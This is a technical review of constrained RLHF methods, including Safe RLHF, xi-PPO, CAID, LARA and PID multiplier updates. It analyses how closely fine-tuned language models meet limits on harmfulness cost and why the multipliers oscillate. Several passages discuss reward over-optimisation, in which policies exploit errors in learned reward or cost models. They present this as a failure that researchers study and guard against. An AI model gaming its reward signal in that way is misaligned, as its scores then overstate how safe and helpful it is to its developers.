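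Training depends on the size of each cost as well as on whether its sign matches the label, because size also affects the average. Still, a cost model that puts about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero cannot verify a harmful-response rate of 2.45%. That figure is credible because people labelled the responses. During training, however, the multiplier depended only on the cost model's scores. The team recommends adding checks before and after the language model generates a response.

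### The comparison with fixed weights

To test whether adjusting λ helps, the researchers also trained models on $r - \nu c$ with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced models, but these still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

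This result is somewhat puzzling because, with a KL penalty, each value of λ has exactly one best policy. A run with λ fixed at the right value should therefore reach the same policy as a run that adjusts λ to that value. If both runs had converged under the same objective, Safe RLHF could match the best fixed λ on that objective but not beat it.

The coarse grid may explain part of the gap, since the best weight could lie between two of the values tried. The runs may also have stopped before converging, in which case the final model depends on how λ changed during training. A penalty that is strong early and weak later could then do better than any constant one. If the fixed-weight runs were not normalised by dividing by 1 + ν, a weight of 100 would have made the cost signal far larger than the KL penalty, and the model could have drifted much further from its starting point. GPT-4's judgements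 also measure something different from the learned scores that training optimised.

The argument that the multiplier reduces tuning work is stronger than the argument that it gives better results than fixed weights. A developer using fixed weights has to train several models and compare them, while Safe RLHF reached a workable balance in one run. But the multiplier has its own settings to tune, so the reduction is smaller than a comparison of seven runs with one suggests.

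### What the training curve can establish

Dai and colleagues plot λ and the moving average of the cost over about 300 steps of Beaver-v1's training. They present the plot as evidence that the method lowers λ once the model satisfies the limit, which preserves harmlessness without over-optimising it. The update rule should produce this behaviour, so the plot is useful evidence that the mechanism operated in a real language model.

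The plot is much weaker evidence about where the cost ends up. It covers a single run with a single limit, and λ moves slowly when it is small, so such a run can end long before it settles. Suppose that λ starts at 1, the average cost stays 1 below the limit, and λ would have to fall to 0.05 before the cost rose back to the limit. At the first round's step size, λ would reach only about 0.25 after 300 updates and 0.05 after about 1,900. A run that ended before then would finish with the cost below the limit, even though the limit was binding. A run that started with too small a λ could just as easily finish above the limit.

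The finished model's cost also depends on which checkpoint the researchers chose, as well as on λ. To keep the policy from exploiting errors in the scoring models, they compared checkpoints from each run using the unified scoring models and human evaluation on a small test set. They picked one that was well trained but not yet over-optimised, and did the same for the competing methods.

The plots of the finished models' costs also don't settle whether the multiplier λ controls the final cost. They use the unified cost model, which has a different scale from the cost models used in training. They also cover responses generated by always picking the most likely next word, whereas training sampled responses with considerable randomness. An average cost read from those plots therefore cannot be compared directly with a limit of 0 or −3. A proper test would train the same model under several limits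 and from several starting values of λ, then measure the final cost with the cost model used in training. If the multiplier controls the outcome, the final cost should follow the limit and not depend on the starting value.

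## Training a dialogue model to hit reward targets

In most work on cost limits, finishing exactly at the limit is a side effect, but Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) made it the goal in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They used multipliers to bring two reward scores to chosen targets and hold them there, because they expected scores above the targets to make the model worse. This early experiment was small, using the 2019 model GPT-2 and taking 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for each main run. Neither score measured harm. But the researchers compared one-sided limits with exact targets in the same set-up, and that difference also matters for cost limits.

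### Where more reward stops helping

The model had to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of transcripts of human conversations. One reward was the METEOR score, which measures how closely the wording of the model's line matches the real one, with credit for synonyms. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier assigned the model's line the same purpose as the real one, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

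The researchers first trained models on one score at a time with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and no KL penalty. They rated the results on a held-out measure that averaged three metrics of overlap with the real line and three metrics of the variety and length of the model's text. As either reward increased, the held-out measure rose and then fell. They called the reward at which it peaked the proxy point, and they used the proxy points as targets because higher rewards went with worse text. The main runs had targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

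Moskovitz and colleagues chose the held-out measure because it rose and then fell with both rewards, and they didn't intend it as a model of human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether a method stops at a known turning point, but it is weak evidence that real reward models have one. Other work suggests that many do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines even in methods that train no separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as a single setting increases the strength of optimisation.

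The search is harder with two rewards because training on one also changes the other. The researchers fitted a surface to the held-out measure of true quality as a function of both scores and used its highest point as the targets. These targets worked better than targets found for each score alone. Finding them took ten full runs, so the team also tried an automatic search that adjusts the targets during one run of twice the usual length. It performed well, although in one example it stopped at a lower peak of the surface. Both approaches use the held-out measure repeatedly, which would be expensive if it relied on human judgement.

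### At least, at most and exactly

The researchers compared three ways of turning the targets into constraints.

| Variant | What training maximises | Condition on each score |
|---|---|---|
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At least the target |
| All-PPO | A weighted sum of the two scores, with a limit on drift | At most the target |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Exactly the target |

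µ-PPO and ξ-PPO use the KL term as the main objective rather than as a penalty. Without the reward targets, the best policy would be the unchanged reference model, so only the targets move the policy away from it.

On average over five runs, µ-PPO roughly reached or exceeded both targets, and its intent score kept rising after it passed 0.48. All-PPO stayed below both targets, and ξ-PPO settled close to them. By the end of training, ξ-PPO had the best held-out score, slightly ahead of µ-PPO. Both beat ordinary PPO with fixed reward weights, even though the researchers gave PPO ten tuning runs, as many as they used to find the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues think µ-PPO may have scored slightly lower because it rose past the intent target. That is plausible, but the gap is small and comes from a single dataset.

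All-PPO did worse than the other two. The researchers attribute this to instability, because its objective rewards raising the same scores that its conditions hold down. ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO in three runs of three times the usual length, but one of its runs became unstable about two-thirds of the way through, and its METEOR score fell below the target. The theory behind this kind of training guarantees only that averages over the course of training converge, not that the final model does.

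A target on the average also doesn't fix the score of any individual response. Each response has an intent score of 0 or 1, so a model that meets the target of 0.48 matches the intended purpose about 48% of the time. The paper prints three sample responses from ξ-PPO, one of which matched.

The team then tested whether the targets were in the right place by making both of them 10% lower or 10% higher. With lower targets, ξ-PPO improved faster at first, because it met them sooner and could start moving back towards the reference model, but it levelled off at a lower quality. With higher targets, training ignored drift and pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. The way the method combines its aims accounts for this. Each policy update uses

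$$(2 - w_1 - w_2)\,A_{\mathrm{KL}} + w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2,$$

where $A_{\mathrm{KL}}$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ estimate how much better than average a choice is for closeness, METEOR and intent. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from the two multipliers and cannot exceed 1. If both scores stay below their targets for long enough, both weights approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches zero.

### Why a one-sided limit lets a score drift

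Leaving aside the bounds on the weights, the multiplier µ for "at least the target" and the multiplier ξ for "exactly the target" follow almost the same rule. With $v$ for the average score, θ for the target and η for the step size,

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(\theta - v)\big), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta\,(\theta - v).$$

Suppose the intent score stays at 0.52, 0.04 above its target, both multipliers start at 0.06, and η is 1. Over three updates, µ falls to 0.02 and then to 0, where it stays, while ξ falls to 0.02, −0.02 and then −0.06. The negative ξ penalizes the score, so training pushes it back down. When µ is zero, it has no effect, and only the rest of training influences the score. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this difference geometrically, with an inequality blocking movement in one direction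 and an equality blocking it in both.

The rest of training can easily push a score further past its target. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that improving one score may carry another past its target. If lines that match the wording of the real ones also tend to match their intent, then raising METEOR to 0.23 could lift the intent score above 0.48 even with no weight on intent. The implementation may have added to the drift, because µ-PPO passes its multipliers through a sigmoid, which keeps every weight above zero. A score that has already met its target therefore still gets a small upward push.

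A cost limit is also one-sided. Costs below it are allowed, and the multiplier never pushes a low cost back up. ξ-PPO's success in hitting its targets is therefore not evidence that a cost-limited model will finish at its limit. All-PPO is the closer comparison because it has ceilings and an objective that pushes up against them. It finished below those ceilings, but its instability makes that result hard to interpret.

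Training with a one-sided limit can still finish close to that limit when the objective strongly opposes it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Raising that probability lowered accuracy, which discouraged going beyond 70%. With 15 of the 20 multiplier step sizes they tried, the classifier finished within one percentage point of the target. With the five smallest, it missed because the multiplier grew too slowly. When they used the same 20 numbers as fixed penalty weights, none hit the target, although they note that a finer search might have found one that did.

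Replacing a cost limit with an exact cost target would not change the best policy when the limit is binding, but it can lower the objective when the limit is loose, as with the limit of 2.8 in the two-answer example. An exact target of 2.8 would require the model to give the full answer 95% of the time, which takes a λ of about −0.24 instead of zero. Training would then add about 0.24 points to the reward for each extra point of cost, and the objective would still fall slightly, from 2.43 to 2.41, because of the larger KL penalty.

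An exact target makes sense for a reward with a proxy point, because scores above or below that point go with worse text. A lower cost is undesirable only if it comes with a loss of helpfulness. But developers sometimes choose a cost limit much as Moskovitz and colleagues chose their targets. Du and colleagues found that a looser limit made their model more helpful and less harmless, and chose 1.495 because it balanced the two well. A limit chosen this way represents a preferred trade-off, so a model whose cost ends well below it has missed the balance its developers wanted.

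### Multipliers that are slow to let go

Moskovitz and colleagues bounded the weights to keep noisy updates from destabilising training. µ-PPO uses a sigmoid to keep each weight between 0 and 1. ξ-PPO uses a tanh curve to keep each weight between −1 and 1, because its weights must be able to turn negative. The researchers also found that the multipliers needed little or no momentum, a common optimiser setting that carries part of each step into the next. With more momentum, the weights stayed high for too long after a score had met its target, or low for too long after it had slipped.

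Suppose a score has long been below its target by a fixed amount and then rises above it by the same amount. With a momentum of 0.9, a common value for training neural networks, the multiplier keeps rising for six more updates before it starts to fall. With the 0.1 that the researchers used, it starts to fall immediately.

In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) measured the slack that can remain when a multiplier falls too slowly after a long violation. They trained image classifiers in which each layer could keep at most 30% of its parameters. With plain multiplier updates, the layers finished about 5 to 28 percentage points below that limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. A momentum of 0.3 left similar slack and reduced accuracy to 82.5%.

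One remedy, proposed in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), is to reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the model meets the limit. When Sohrabi and colleagues tested this, it removed nearly all the slack and raised accuracy to 85.3%, although some layers exceeded the limit by up to 1.2 points. It worked there because the number of parameters in use is easy to measure, but the average cost of a language model's responses is a noisy estimate. In the two-answer example, the measured cost of a policy exactly at the limit of 0 would fall below it about half the time, and each of those readings would reset λ from the correct 0.775 to zero.

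In ξ-PPO, the weight is the tanh of a stored multiplier, which adds further delay because tanh flattens near its bounds. When the stored value is 2, the weight is 0.96 and the slope of tanh is about 0.07. This slope scales both the update of the stored value and its conversion to a weight, so the weight responds to the same error about 200 times more slowly than when the stored value is 0.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they reimplemented ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used large batches, which meant fewer updates, and found that tanh kept the multiplier high for too long after the model had met its target, and low for too long in the opposite case. They replaced tanh with clipping, which limits the multiplier to between −1 and 1. A clipped multiplier can move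 away from its bound at full speed as soon as the error changes sign.

Their version was closer to ordinary RLHF than the original was. They trained Alpaca-7B on a single learned reward and used an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They found the proxy point in several runs and took the most conservative one as the target. The learned reward stayed near that target, but the gold reward kept changing, and response lengths varied unpredictably during training. Since ξ-PPO competed with their own method, they had less reason to tune it carefully. Still, quality changed even while the learned score held steady, because responses with the same score can differ in quality.

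## Solving for the multiplier first: how closely trained models meet a chosen limit

In Safe RLHF and ξ-PPO, training starts with a guess for each multiplier and corrects it while the language model is also changing. With a KL penalty, developers can instead compute λ before fine-tuning and then train the model once with λ fixed. Huang and colleagues built their one-shot method on this idea, partly to avoid the instability of alternating updates. If λ were correct and training reached the best policy for it, the model's score would equal any binding limit. Several groups have compared the limit they set with the score their models reached, so we can check how often this happens.

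### Finding λ without training a model

For each λ, the dual function $g(\lambda)$ is the highest value the Lagrangian can reach over all policies. The closed-form policy reaches that value, and substituting it gives

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda d.$$

The best multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises $g$. Because $g$ is convex, any local minimum is also a global one. The slope of $g$ at a given λ is the limit minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ, so when the slope is negative, the cost is above the limit and λ should rise. With several limits, each has its own λ, and $g$ is still convex.

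In the two-answer example with β = 1 and a limit of 0, $g$ falls from 2.43 at λ = 0 to 1.37 at λ = 0.775, then rises to 1.43 at λ = 1. A search between 0 and 1 starts at 0.5, where the expected cost is 1, so λ must be higher. At 0.75 the cost is 0.08, still slightly above the limit. At 0.875 it is −0.27 and at 0.8125 it is −0.11, both below the limit. After these four trials, λ must lie between 0.75 and 0.8125.

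These trials don't require a trained model, because the formula uses only responses from the reference model. Developers can sample and score those responses once and reuse the scores for every λ and limit. To estimate the expected cost at a given λ, they weight each response by $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$, take the weighted average cost for each prompt, and then average over prompts. Huang and colleagues did this with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

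They then fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. A program drew each ranking at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula using $r - \lambda c$ as the score, so the response with the higher score was usually preferred.

Huang and colleagues state each limit as a minimum improvement over the reference model's average safety score, which is the cost with its sign flipped. Adding a constant to the cost of every response to the same prompt doesn't change this improvement, so the method can use a cost model without a meaningful zero. But a model can meet such a limit while its average response still counts as unsafe. In the experiments described next, the reference model had an average cost of 6.96 on the test prompts. An improvement of 5 would leave the average at 1.96, and reaching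 zero would take an improvement of about 7.

### Updating λ between rounds of training

Zhang and colleagues object that the best λ for a perfect policy may be wrong for a real network, and Li and colleagues make the same point. Zhang and colleagues' method, CAID, starts from the one-shot λ and then alternates between two steps:

1. Sample responses from the current model, measure its safety improvement, and raise λ in proportion to any shortfall, or lower it if the improvement exceeds the limit.
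2. Fine-tune the model on pairs ranked with the new $r - \lambda c$.

The first step estimated how far the model fell short of its limit from 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, then added 0.01 times that shortfall to λ, so a 3-point shortfall would raise λ by 0.03. In theory, the second step finds the network's best policy for the new λ every time, but in practice each of the four rounds was a single pass through the training data.

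The main test used the PKU-SafeRLHF data, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B as the reference model, and the reward and cost models from Beaver-v1. The one-shot models trained for the same number of passes.

| Improvement required | One-shot: reached | One-shot: result | CAID: reached | CAID: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 2.65 short | 3.47 | 0.47 over |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.12 short | 3.47 | 0.53 short |
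| 5 | 2.29 | 2.71 short | 5.76 | 0.76 over |
| 6 | 5.23 | 0.77 short | 6.15 | 0.15 over |
| 7 | 6.50 | 0.50 short | 7.14 | 0.14 over |
| 8 | 9.29 | 1.29 over | 8.73 | 0.73 over |
| 9 | 9.57 | 0.57 over | 11.42 | 2.42 over |

CAID halved the average miss, from about 1.5 points to 0.74. For required safety improvements of 3, 4, 6 and 7, the 95% confidence interval for CAID's improvement includes the required value, so those models matched the limit to within the test's uncertainty. CAID overshot slightly at 5 and 8, and clearly at 9. None of the one-shot intervals includes the required value. The CAID results for 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places for both helpfulness and safety, so they probably come from the same model, which would leave only six separate CAID results in the table.

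The one-shot models probably fell short of the best policy for the λ they were given, and a wrong λ can't fully explain their misses. The CAID models were more helpful than the one-shot models at all seven limits, by 0.4 to 2.7 points, and safer at six of them. A policy that scores worse than another on both helpfulness and safety can't be the best one for any λ, unless it stays much closer to the reference model.

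It is also unclear how much of CAID's advantage comes from updating λ. In the one run whose λ the researchers plot, with a required improvement of 6, λ stayed between about 0.51 and 0.56. After each round, they scored the model on a small validation set to choose which version to keep. Their account of training time suggests that the one-shot runs had no such step, so part of the gain could come from choosing the best of several versions.

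Huang and colleagues had earlier reported better results for the one-shot method with the same reference model and cost model. They required safety improvements of −1.4, 0.1, 1.2, 2.8, 3.5, 4.2, 4.5 and 5.4, where a negative value lets the model become less safe. They reported that the calculation predicted the measured improvements well and that the models "nearly satisfied" the limits, which suggests that any shortfalls were small. In the later test, the one-shot models fell more than 2 points short at limits of 3, 4 and 5. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the difference. More likely, the results depend heavily on how the fine-tuning is set up.

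### Two limits at once

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with one limit on harmlessness and another on humour. They tried 14 pairs of limits.

| Required harmlessness, humour | Change in helpfulness | Required harmlessness, humour | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.45 | +0.90 | 0.55, 0.90 | +0.60 |
| 0.20, 0.20 | +1.11 | 0.60, 0.80 | +0.61 |
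| 0.30, 1.20 | +0.84 | 0.65, 0.35 | +0.65 |
| 0.30, 0.30 | +0.99 | 0.70, 0.25 | +0.60 |
| 0.40, 0.40 | +0.91 | 0.90, 0.60 | +0.28 |
| 0.45, 0.70 | +0.69 | 0.95, 0.55 | +0.27 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | +0.78 | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.02 |

The researchers plot the models' improvements and report that they generally satisfy both limits, with results close to the required values. The limits also seem to have affected helpfulness, since a model gained less of it than another whenever its pair of limits was at least as strict on both counts.

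Tightening the two limits reduced the helpfulness gain by quite different amounts. Starting from 0.30 for each, raising the humour requirement by 0.90 reduced the gain by 0.15. Raising the harmlessness requirement by 0.40, with almost the same humour requirement, reduced it by 0.39. This difference shows why each limit needs its own multiplier, though it doesn't mean that harmlessness inherently reduces helpfulness more, because the scores have different scales.

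### Constrained and primal-dual DPO

The constrained DPO method of Liu, Zheng and Sun also fits a model for each λ and then adjusts λ. Their published figures cover only a limit of 0, and the model was close to that limit with λ = 0.4 and far below it with λ = 1. Huang and colleagues criticise the method for fitting a new model at every step when reweighted samples would give the slope of $g$ with much less computation. They also point out that the update doesn't stop λ from going below zero, which would turn the limit into an exact target like those in ξ-PPO.

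Primal-dual DPO trains two networks instead of Safe RLHF's three. Loosening the limit made Du and colleagues' model more helpful, so the limit does influence training. This is weaker evidence than comparing the final cost with the limit, because a model can respond to a change in its limit and still finish well above or below it.

### Why an exact λ can miss

One reason is that the network may be unable to represent the policy for which λ is correct. Zhang and colleagues measure this expressiveness gap with a number ν. For any policy, the network must have some setting whose response probabilities differ from that policy's by at most ν in total for every prompt. Its KL divergence from the reference model must also be within ν of that policy's. If the network finds its best policy for the exact λ, they prove that its expected cost differs from the ideal policy's by at most

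$$\sqrt{2 L\,(M + \beta + M\lambda)\,\nu}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible size of the reward or of the cost's distance from the limit, and $L$ bounds how fast the expected cost can change with λ. In the two-answer example with a limit of 0, $M$ is 3, $L$ is 4 and λ is 0.775. A network with ν = 0.01 could miss the limit by up to 0.71, which is large when the costs range only from −1 to 3. Because of the square root, making ν four times smaller only halves the bound.

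Zhang and colleagues argue that ν should be small because large networks are very flexible and fine-tuned models stay close to their reference models. But ν is hard to measure for a real language model, and their experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The theory doesn't explain CAID's better results either. Its bound for the iterative method is looser, at 1.54 in the same example if the two methods settle on similar values of λ. CAID's advantage in practice probably comes from better fitting, which the basic theorems leave out because they assume that training finds the network's best policy.

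Sampling adds another error. Suppose the careful answer to some prompt has a 1% chance under the reference model. A sample of 64 responses will miss it about 53% of the time. The calculation would then treat the prompt as having no safe answer and might compensate with a higher λ. Missing a rare answer that is harmful and highly rewarded would have the opposite effect. A small β makes sampling errors worse because the weighted average then depends on only a few responses.

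Chittepu and colleagues prove that the error in λ shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but their bound on the error is far too loose to help developers choose a sample size. One term in the bound grows exponentially as β falls. In the two-answer example, even with β = 1 and λ capped at 1, bringing that term below 0.1 would take more than 10²³ responses per prompt. Real errors are much smaller than the bound, and resampling the data estimates them better.

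The tests above also don't detect errors in the cost model, because they used that model both to set the limit and to measure the result. When Zhang and colleagues compared the cost model with human judgements, it identified the safer of two responses in 77.80% of pairs. A language model that exactly meets its limit by this measure could therefore still be more harmful than intended. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores cause only small violations of the limit, but they measure those errors on the reference model's responses. Fine-tuning moves the model towards other responses, where the errors may be larger.

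Finally, the test prompts can differ from the prompts used to adjust λ. The reference model's average cost was 7.72 on the 600 training prompts used to adjust λ and 6.96 on the test prompts, a difference of 0.76, which is about as large as CAID's average miss. If fine-tuning lowers the cost equally on both sets, this difference doesn't affect how closely the model meets a limit on improvement, but it does affect how closely the model meets a limit on the cost itself.

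### Applying λ while generating text

LARA, the method from Chittepu and colleagues, avoids fitting errors by leaving the language model unchanged. It computes λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, then generates 20 responses to each new prompt and picks the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. The researchers tested it at eight cost limits on a Llama model with three billion parameters.

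| Cost limit | Realised cost | Slack | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| −3 | −3.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −3.5 | −3.64 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| −3.75 | −3.89 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| −4 | −4.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −4.25 | −4.38 | 0.13 | 1.66 |
| −4.5 | −4.52 | 0.02 | 17.4 |
| −5 | not achievable | – | none |

The results closely match the theory of binding limits. Without any penalty, the selected responses had an average cost of −3.503, so limits of −2 and −3 had no effect and λ was zero. From −3.50 to −4.25, each time the limit was tightened by 0.25, the realised cost fell by 0.24 or 0.25. Near −4.5, few safer responses were left to choose from, so lowering the cost by a further 0.14 required a more than tenfold increase in λ.

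The steady slack of about 0.13 is at least partly deliberate. The researchers recomputed λ on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and used the 97.5th percentile, so they usually penalised cost a little more than their best estimate required. No penalty was needed at the limit of −3.50, because the unpenalised cost was already just below it. The selection rule may also add to the slack, because it always returns the top-scoring response, whereas the closed-form policy gives other responses some probability.

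This close match supports the view that imperfect fine-tuning causes much of the one-shot method's error, although the experiments used different models and cost scales. A developer can also change the limit without retraining, but each answer requires generating and scoring 20 responses. Safe RLHF still achieved a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in the same paper's tests.

Some methods that need less compute use $r - \lambda c$ to steer each word as the model writes it, but λ is only a rough guide there, because choosing the next word correctly would require averaging over every possible way to finish the response. Chittepu and colleagues tried three such methods on the Llama model. On the learned scores, all three produced responses that were less harmful than the starting model's but also less helpful.

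## Oscillating multipliers: from PID control to optimistic updates

Methods that fix λ before training avoid a problem that can affect Safe RLHF and similar methods, which adjust λ while the policy is also changing. The cost and λ can swing around their correct values instead of settling, and a model saved partway through a swing may be well above or below its limit. A typical cycle has four stages:

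1. The expected cost rises above the limit, and λ starts to grow.
2. The heavier penalty brings the cost down, but λ keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit.
3. λ is now at its highest, so the cost keeps falling and ends up below the limit. λ starts to shrink.
4. λ keeps shrinking until the cost has climbed back to the limit. The penalty is then at its weakest, and the cost carries on past the limit.

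The delay arises because λ is a running total of past excesses. Engineers call a controller that acts on a running total an integral controller. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out that the standard multiplier update is an integral controller. A running total peaks only when the quantity being added changes sign, so in a regular cycle λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag while training a simulated four-legged robot.

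### How large a step is too large

The two-answer example shows when swings die out. Here β = 1, the limit is 0, and we assume the policy becomes the best one for the new λ after every update. Near the solution, at λ ≈ 0.775, the expected cost falls by 3 per unit increase in λ. If λ is too low by a small amount $e$, the cost is about $3e$ above the limit, and an update with step size η adds $3\eta e$ to λ. Each update therefore multiplies the error by $1 - 3\eta$.

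The error shrinks without changing sign if η is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it changes sign at every update but still shrinks, and above 2/3 it oscillates indefinitely. Each run in the table starts at λ = 0.6.

| Step size | Expected cost at the start and after each of three updates | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61, 0.17, 0.06, 0.02 | Settles smoothly |
| 0.5 | 0.61, −0.33, 0.12, −0.06 | Swings and settles |
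| 0.75 | 0.61, −0.61, 0.61, −0.61 | Keeps swinging |

These thresholds depend on the KL penalty β, because the 3 is the variance of the cost divided by β. With β = 0.1, the 3 becomes 30, and permanent swings begin at a step size of about 0.067. Safe RLHF's logarithmic update makes the effective step size grow with λ, so swings are more likely when λ is large.

A real policy moves towards its new optimum gradually. Suppose that after each update the cost moves only a tenth of the way towards its new value. Near the solution, a step size of 0.2 then produces cycles of about 25 updates, and each overshoot is about half the size of the one before. Only step sizes below about 0.009 avoid swings altogether. But because of the slow response, small swings now die out even at step sizes far above 2/3.

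Averaging the cost over recent batches adds a different delay. If the policy responds at once but λ depends on the average cost of the last ten batches, permanent swings begin at a step size of about 0.16 instead of 0.67, so a step size of 0.2, which settled smoothly in the table, would never settle.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering. With $C_k$ for the measured cost at update $k$ and $d$ for the limit, their rule is

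$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + C_k - d),$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(C_k - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\; C_k - C_{k-1})\big).$$

The integral term, $K_I I$, is the ordinary multiplier, with $K_I$ as its step size. It can't be dropped, because a binding limit requires a positive λ even when the excess is zero. The proportional term depends only on the current excess, so it disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term raises λ whenever the cost is rising, even below the limit, and has no effect when the cost is falling.

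Suppose $K_I$ is 0.1, $K_P$ is 0.5, the cost is 2 above the limit and $I$ has reached 10. The ordinary multiplier would be 1, and the proportional term raises it to 2. If the next measurement is 1 below the limit, $I$ falls to 9. The ordinary multiplier would be 0.9, but the proportional term cuts it to 0.4. If $K_D$ is also 0.5, a rise in cost from 3 below the limit to 1 below it would add 1 to λ while the cost is still below the limit.

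The proportional term helps when the policy responds slowly. In the slow version of the two-answer example, with a step size of 0.2, setting $K_P$ to 1 removes almost all of the overshoot. But if the policy responds immediately, any $K_P$ above 1/3 prevents λ from settling. The right $K_P$ therefore depends on how fast the policy responds, which developers may not know in advance.

### Tests on simulated robots

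Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Touching a hazard adds to an episode's cost. With the ordinary multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments.

The main comparison used four tasks, with cost limits of 25 for a simple point robot, 50 for a car, and 50 and 200 for two tasks with the four-legged robot. The measure was the total amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training, averaged over four runs. When $K_I$ was below 0.1, adding a proportional term reduced this total on all four tasks. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and adding the proportional term made little difference.

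Raising $K_I$ on its own also made the swings smaller, whereas in the table above it makes them larger. This is probably because the robots' policies changed slowly, so a fast multiplier could stop a rising cost before it went far past the limit. But the robots then earned less reward, because noise in the measured cost made the penalty jump between extremes. Combining a proportional term with a moderate $K_I$ kept the penalty steadier and the reward high.

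Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on one of the four-legged robot's tasks. Both added terms needed smoothing because of noise, and the derivative term was calculated from costs 15 updates apart. This smoothing brings back some of the delay the controller is meant to remove.

Later tests were less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers on simulated control tasks, even after considerable tuning. On a car-navigation task, the average cost was lower with PID than without it (13.72 compared with 16.65), but the 99th percentile, which reflects the worst episodes, was higher (83 compared with 64).

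Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that the swings persisted with PID. They replaced the running total with a weighted average of past excesses, so that a long early violation could not build up a very large penalty. Their full method exceeded the limit less often during training than the other methods they tested. It also changed how the agent estimated costs and explored, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new multiplier.

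The weighted average fades to zero once the excess disappears, so it cannot hold λ above zero at a binding limit. In the two-answer example, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ adding up to 1, the only level at which the cost could settle was about 0.6 above the limit.

### Why momentum can make the swings worse

Momentum seems a natural remedy for an unsteady multiplier, since it smooths the training of neural networks. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that it is a special case of their own controller, which has proportional and integral terms. For a step size α and a positive momentum $m$, ordinary momentum is equivalent to

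$$K_I = \frac{\alpha}{1-m}, \qquad K_P = -\frac{\alpha m}{(1-m)^2},$$

with the proportional term acting on a moving average of the excess. With α = 0.01 and $m$ = 0.9, $K_I$ is 0.1 and $K_P$ is −0.9. The negative sign is the problem. Momentum raises λ more strongly when a violation is already shrinking and less strongly when it is getting worse.

Their controller uses a positive proportional term instead. It raises λ faster than the ordinary update when the excess is above its recent average, and more slowly when the excess is below that average. If the excess has shrunk sharply, the controller lowers λ even though the model still exceeds the limit.

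In the pruning experiment described earlier, this controller left every layer of the image classifier between 1.7 percentage points below its limit and 0.1 above it. Test accuracy was 86.2%, about two points higher than with the ordinary update. In a related test with a single limit on the whole network, an overly large proportional term left the network above that limit.

The pruning experiment measured the constraint exactly, but noisy measurements make the proportional term harder to use. When Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to treat demographic groups equally, a proportional term without smoothing made the multipliers unstable. Heavy smoothing stabilized them, and training accuracy reached 92.4%, compared with 89% for the ordinary update.

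Language-model training has the same difficulty. The sampling error calculated earlier for the two-answer example was about 0.22. An error of that size changes λ by about 0.02 through an integral term with $K_I$ = 0.1, but by about 0.22 through a proportional term with $K_P$ = 1.

### A separate multiplier for every state

Some researchers use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, so that the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. For a language model, this would mean a λ for each prompt. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that such networks make the swings worse. Raising the penalty in one state also raises it in similar states that may be safe. As the policy changes, training visits different states, so the network can lose the penalties it learned for some states that are still hazardous.

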